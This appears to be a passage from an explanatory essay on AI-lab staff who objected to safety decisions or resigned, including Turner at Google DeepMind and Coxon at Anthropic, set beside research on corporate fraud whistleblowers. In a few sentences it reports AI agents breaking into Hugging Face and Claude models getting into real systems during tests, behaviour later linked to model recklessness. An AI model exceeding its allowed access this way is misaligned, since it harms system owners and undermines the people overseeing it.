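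He told his managers that the deal was wrong. In his own time, he also wrote a set of limits and oversight rules that Google could put into government contracts, and he had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He made his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, then sent his proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, it was still with them when Google signed the deal.

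Senior managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign such a deal. He disagreed, and Google did sign one. He writes that the contract contained no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that its limits were weaker than those OpenAI had obtained. While still at Google, he posted on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He then resigned, and published his full account on 15 July.

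Turner had little to threaten Google with when he spoke out, because losing one researcher would hurt it far less than a quarrel with the American government. He seems to have understood this, since he spent much of his time looking for more senior allies. A promise by Dean to resign would have carried more weight. Turner left after the contract was signed, too late to influence that decision, though his departure could make the next one a little harder.

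Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this, and he is not a neutral judge of his own influence.

Dean, one of Google's most famous engineers, also left the company in August. In a later note to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner welcomed this as honouring a pledge Dean had made in 2018, but added that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon deal. Turner had published the essay three weeks before Dean left, but nobody has produced evidence that it persuaded Dean to quit.

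### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unlike Turner, Coxon was unknown to the public until he left. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining research, the kind of work critics most want people to quit. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

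Nolan says the post went up on Monday (7 September), but its identification number, which X generates partly from the time of posting, puts it shortly after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 September. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) links to the post.

Coxon, who had himself left, urged researchers at AI companies to think about what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan says that Coxon called on other employees to follow his lead, which sounds like a call to resign, but Coxon's own words were less specific. He was asking his colleagues at least to speak out, which they could do without giving up their jobs.

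Two of them, Hubinger and Marks, had answered in public by the next morning, without resigning. Their support probably made him much more credible. It is easy to dismiss one leaver as disgruntled or mistaken, but harder when the company's own head of alignment research says he is right. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic didn't punish either of them.

The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026), which also credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. A House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

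On 13 September Coxon appeared on national television in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), which wrongly introduced him as a former safety researcher. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, then asked him to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). CBS News reported that he stood by his warning in his testimony.

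Coxon received a remarkable amount of attention for one researcher, but it is much harder to say what that attention changed. Within days, Amodei called for companies to slow down, but the idea was clearly spreading before Coxon resigned. More than a thousand staff had signed Pacing the Frontier in July. On 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules.

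He also spoke just as the public was learning what AI agents could do. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth the week Coxon left. Coxon told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped prompt him to speak. The same incidents could have moved the senators even if he had said nothing.

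Some experts took the incidents seriously but drew a different lesson from them. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had "generally been security incidents". He thought better security practices might be a more attainable starting point than solving alignment. Anthropic first described its own incidents mainly as operational failures, but after finding the fourth, it put more weight on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Coxon's warning couldn't settle this argument because he had no unpublished test result to offer, so the evidence had to come from other people.

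Coxon's resignation doesn't seem to have moved investors. Ten weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A small fall in demand would be impossible to spot in a sale that size, but his resignation clearly didn't make it hard for the company to raise money. Coxon gave up his job and, unless he had an unusual agreement, any unvested shares.

### How whistleblowers fare in other industries

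Too few AI staff have spoken out for anyone to calculate a reliable rate of retaliation. There are more cases of whistleblowing on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the problem.

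The companies themselves, through their managers or directors, revealed 64 of the frauds. Outsiders and employees acting on their own revealed the other 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit if the share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
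| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Others | 17 | 11% |

Employees came first by a small margin, but their 17% is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers, probably because Dyck and colleagues looked only at very large frauds and credited only the person who started the scandal. For instance, they credit a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember. They may also undercount employees, since insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

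Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That is about 14 of 17 people, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. The employee stayed anonymous in 37% or 45% of cases (the paper gives both figures). One lawyer said his client, a former assistant treasurer at Xerox, would never get another job in corporate America.

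George Galatis, one of the 17, had a job rather like Maya's. He was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran nuclear power stations, and he raised concerns about how one of them handled its spent fuel. He ended up on the cover of *Time*, and regulators took action against the company. But his colleagues turned against him, and he later said he wouldn't do it again.

Retaliation seems to be less common when the stakes are lower. The National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* describes a large international survey in which more than one in three private-sector employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Among the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, the rate was 57% to 67%, between the rates in this survey and the fraud study. This makes sense, because an employee who reports a colleague's false expenses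 threatens the company much less than one who exposes fraud in its accounts. But all three figures rely heavily on what the whistleblowers said, and Beri and Baker's sample probably misses most people whose complaints went smoothly, since they rarely become famous.

AI staff have one advantage over corporate accountants, which is that rival companies badly want their skills and some value their concern about safety. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter now work at Anthropic. Dismissal is still frightening for someone on a visa or with a lot of unvested shares, but it is less likely to end a career.

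Dyck and colleagues also found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees affected whistleblowing, which should worry people who campaign for legal protection. Financial rewards seemed to work better. Someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and such frauds are common in healthcare. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, and healthcare had no more frivolous lawsuits than other industries.

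Protection may still help. The data end in 2004, only two years after the act, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss. Sockin and colleagues' study of workplace reviews also found that workers said more once states restricted NDAs. But protection mostly limits what an employee can lose, rather than giving her something to gain as a reward would. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, but no reward for warnings that prove right.

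Even with rewards, many frauds stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies came under extra scrutiny for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct, so the extra frauds found there give an idea of how many go unnoticed elsewhere. The evidence suggests only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The researchers also estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

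Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how often employees expose fraud. Employees revealed 26 of the 216 known cases, or 12%. If two more frauds stay hidden for every one that comes out, employees expose about 4% of the total. Dangerous AI models may differ from frauds in many ways, and some problems get fixed quietly before anyone outside hears of them. Still, fraud is illegal, Congress has protected the people who report it, and regulators know what to look for. Employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law have none of these advantages.

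### Does staying or leaving do more?

The AI cases look like this side by side:

| Who | What they did | What it cost them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, and several resigned | Those who resigned lost their jobs | Google dropped the contract, and other companies took over the work |
| OpenAI executive, January 2026 | Opposed an "adult mode" inside the company | Her job, for reasons that both sides dispute | Unclear |
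| Two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | Warned executives that monitoring was too weak | No reported penalty | Executives kept to the schedule, and OpenAI improved its monitors after the break-in |
| Google staff, 2026 | Signed a letter against classified military work | No reported penalty | Google signed the contract |
| Turner, 2026 | Campaigned inside Google DeepMind, then resigned and published his account | His job | Google had already signed |
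| Coxon, September 2026 | Resigned with a public warning | His job and probably some shares | More than 100 million views, an invitation to testify and new support for a bill |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, autumn 2026 | Worked with outside safety groups, then published a letter after OpenAI fired them | Their jobs, for reasons that both sides dispute | Twenty members of Congress demanded answers |

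The cases in this table can't show that voice mostly fails and that a dramatic exit gets results, mainly because of how they became public. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 worried employees raise an objection with their managers. Thirty persuade them, and nobody outside the company hears about it. Of the other seventy, sixty give up and ten resign in public, and three of those ten get a law or a company policy changed. Voice and exit each worked 30% of the time, but newspaper readers see only the ten people who tried voice and failed, three of whom then succeeded by leaving.

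People also tend to resign only after trying to change the company from within. Turner left because his campaign had failed, so the company had already made its decision by the time he resigned. People who get their way seldom resign. Comparing what leavers and stayers achieved is therefore somewhat unfair to the leavers, who tend to face companies that have already refused.

The outcomes in the last column also differ in kind. Coxon won attention, while the staff who opposed Maven changed a decision. Attention can lead to laws that bind every company, which would matter more than one cancelled contract, or it can fade within a month. It is too early to tell which will happen in Coxon's case. A person who leaves pretraining without taking another job also removes whatever his work was adding to the danger, but newspapers can't report that effect because nobody can see it.

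A handful of cases can still refute sweeping claims. Maven is evidence that staff can sometimes change a large AI company's mind. A careful warning through the proper channels isn't always enough, since OpenAI's executives didn't act on one that was accurate, specific and months early. Coxon's resignation suggests that one replaceable engineer can get the attention of Congress, although hundreds of others have presumably left AI companies unnoticed.

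The cases also fit Hirschman's idea that exit and voice work best together. Resignations backed the Maven petition, and Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's resignation. The Google letter of 2026 had impressive signatures but, as far as outsiders could tell, no credible threat that the signatories would leave. These are only three cases, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could explain the last one by itself. But the pattern gives people who stay and people who leave a practical reason to coordinate before a decision, while the threat of exit can still affect it.

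Better evidence would have to come from the cases that never became public. The summaries that California's attorney general must publish from 2027 will cover only the reports that reach his office. Each company could tell the public much more by publishing how many safety objections its staff had raised in the past year, how many had changed a decision, and what share of the staff who objected still worked there twelve months later.
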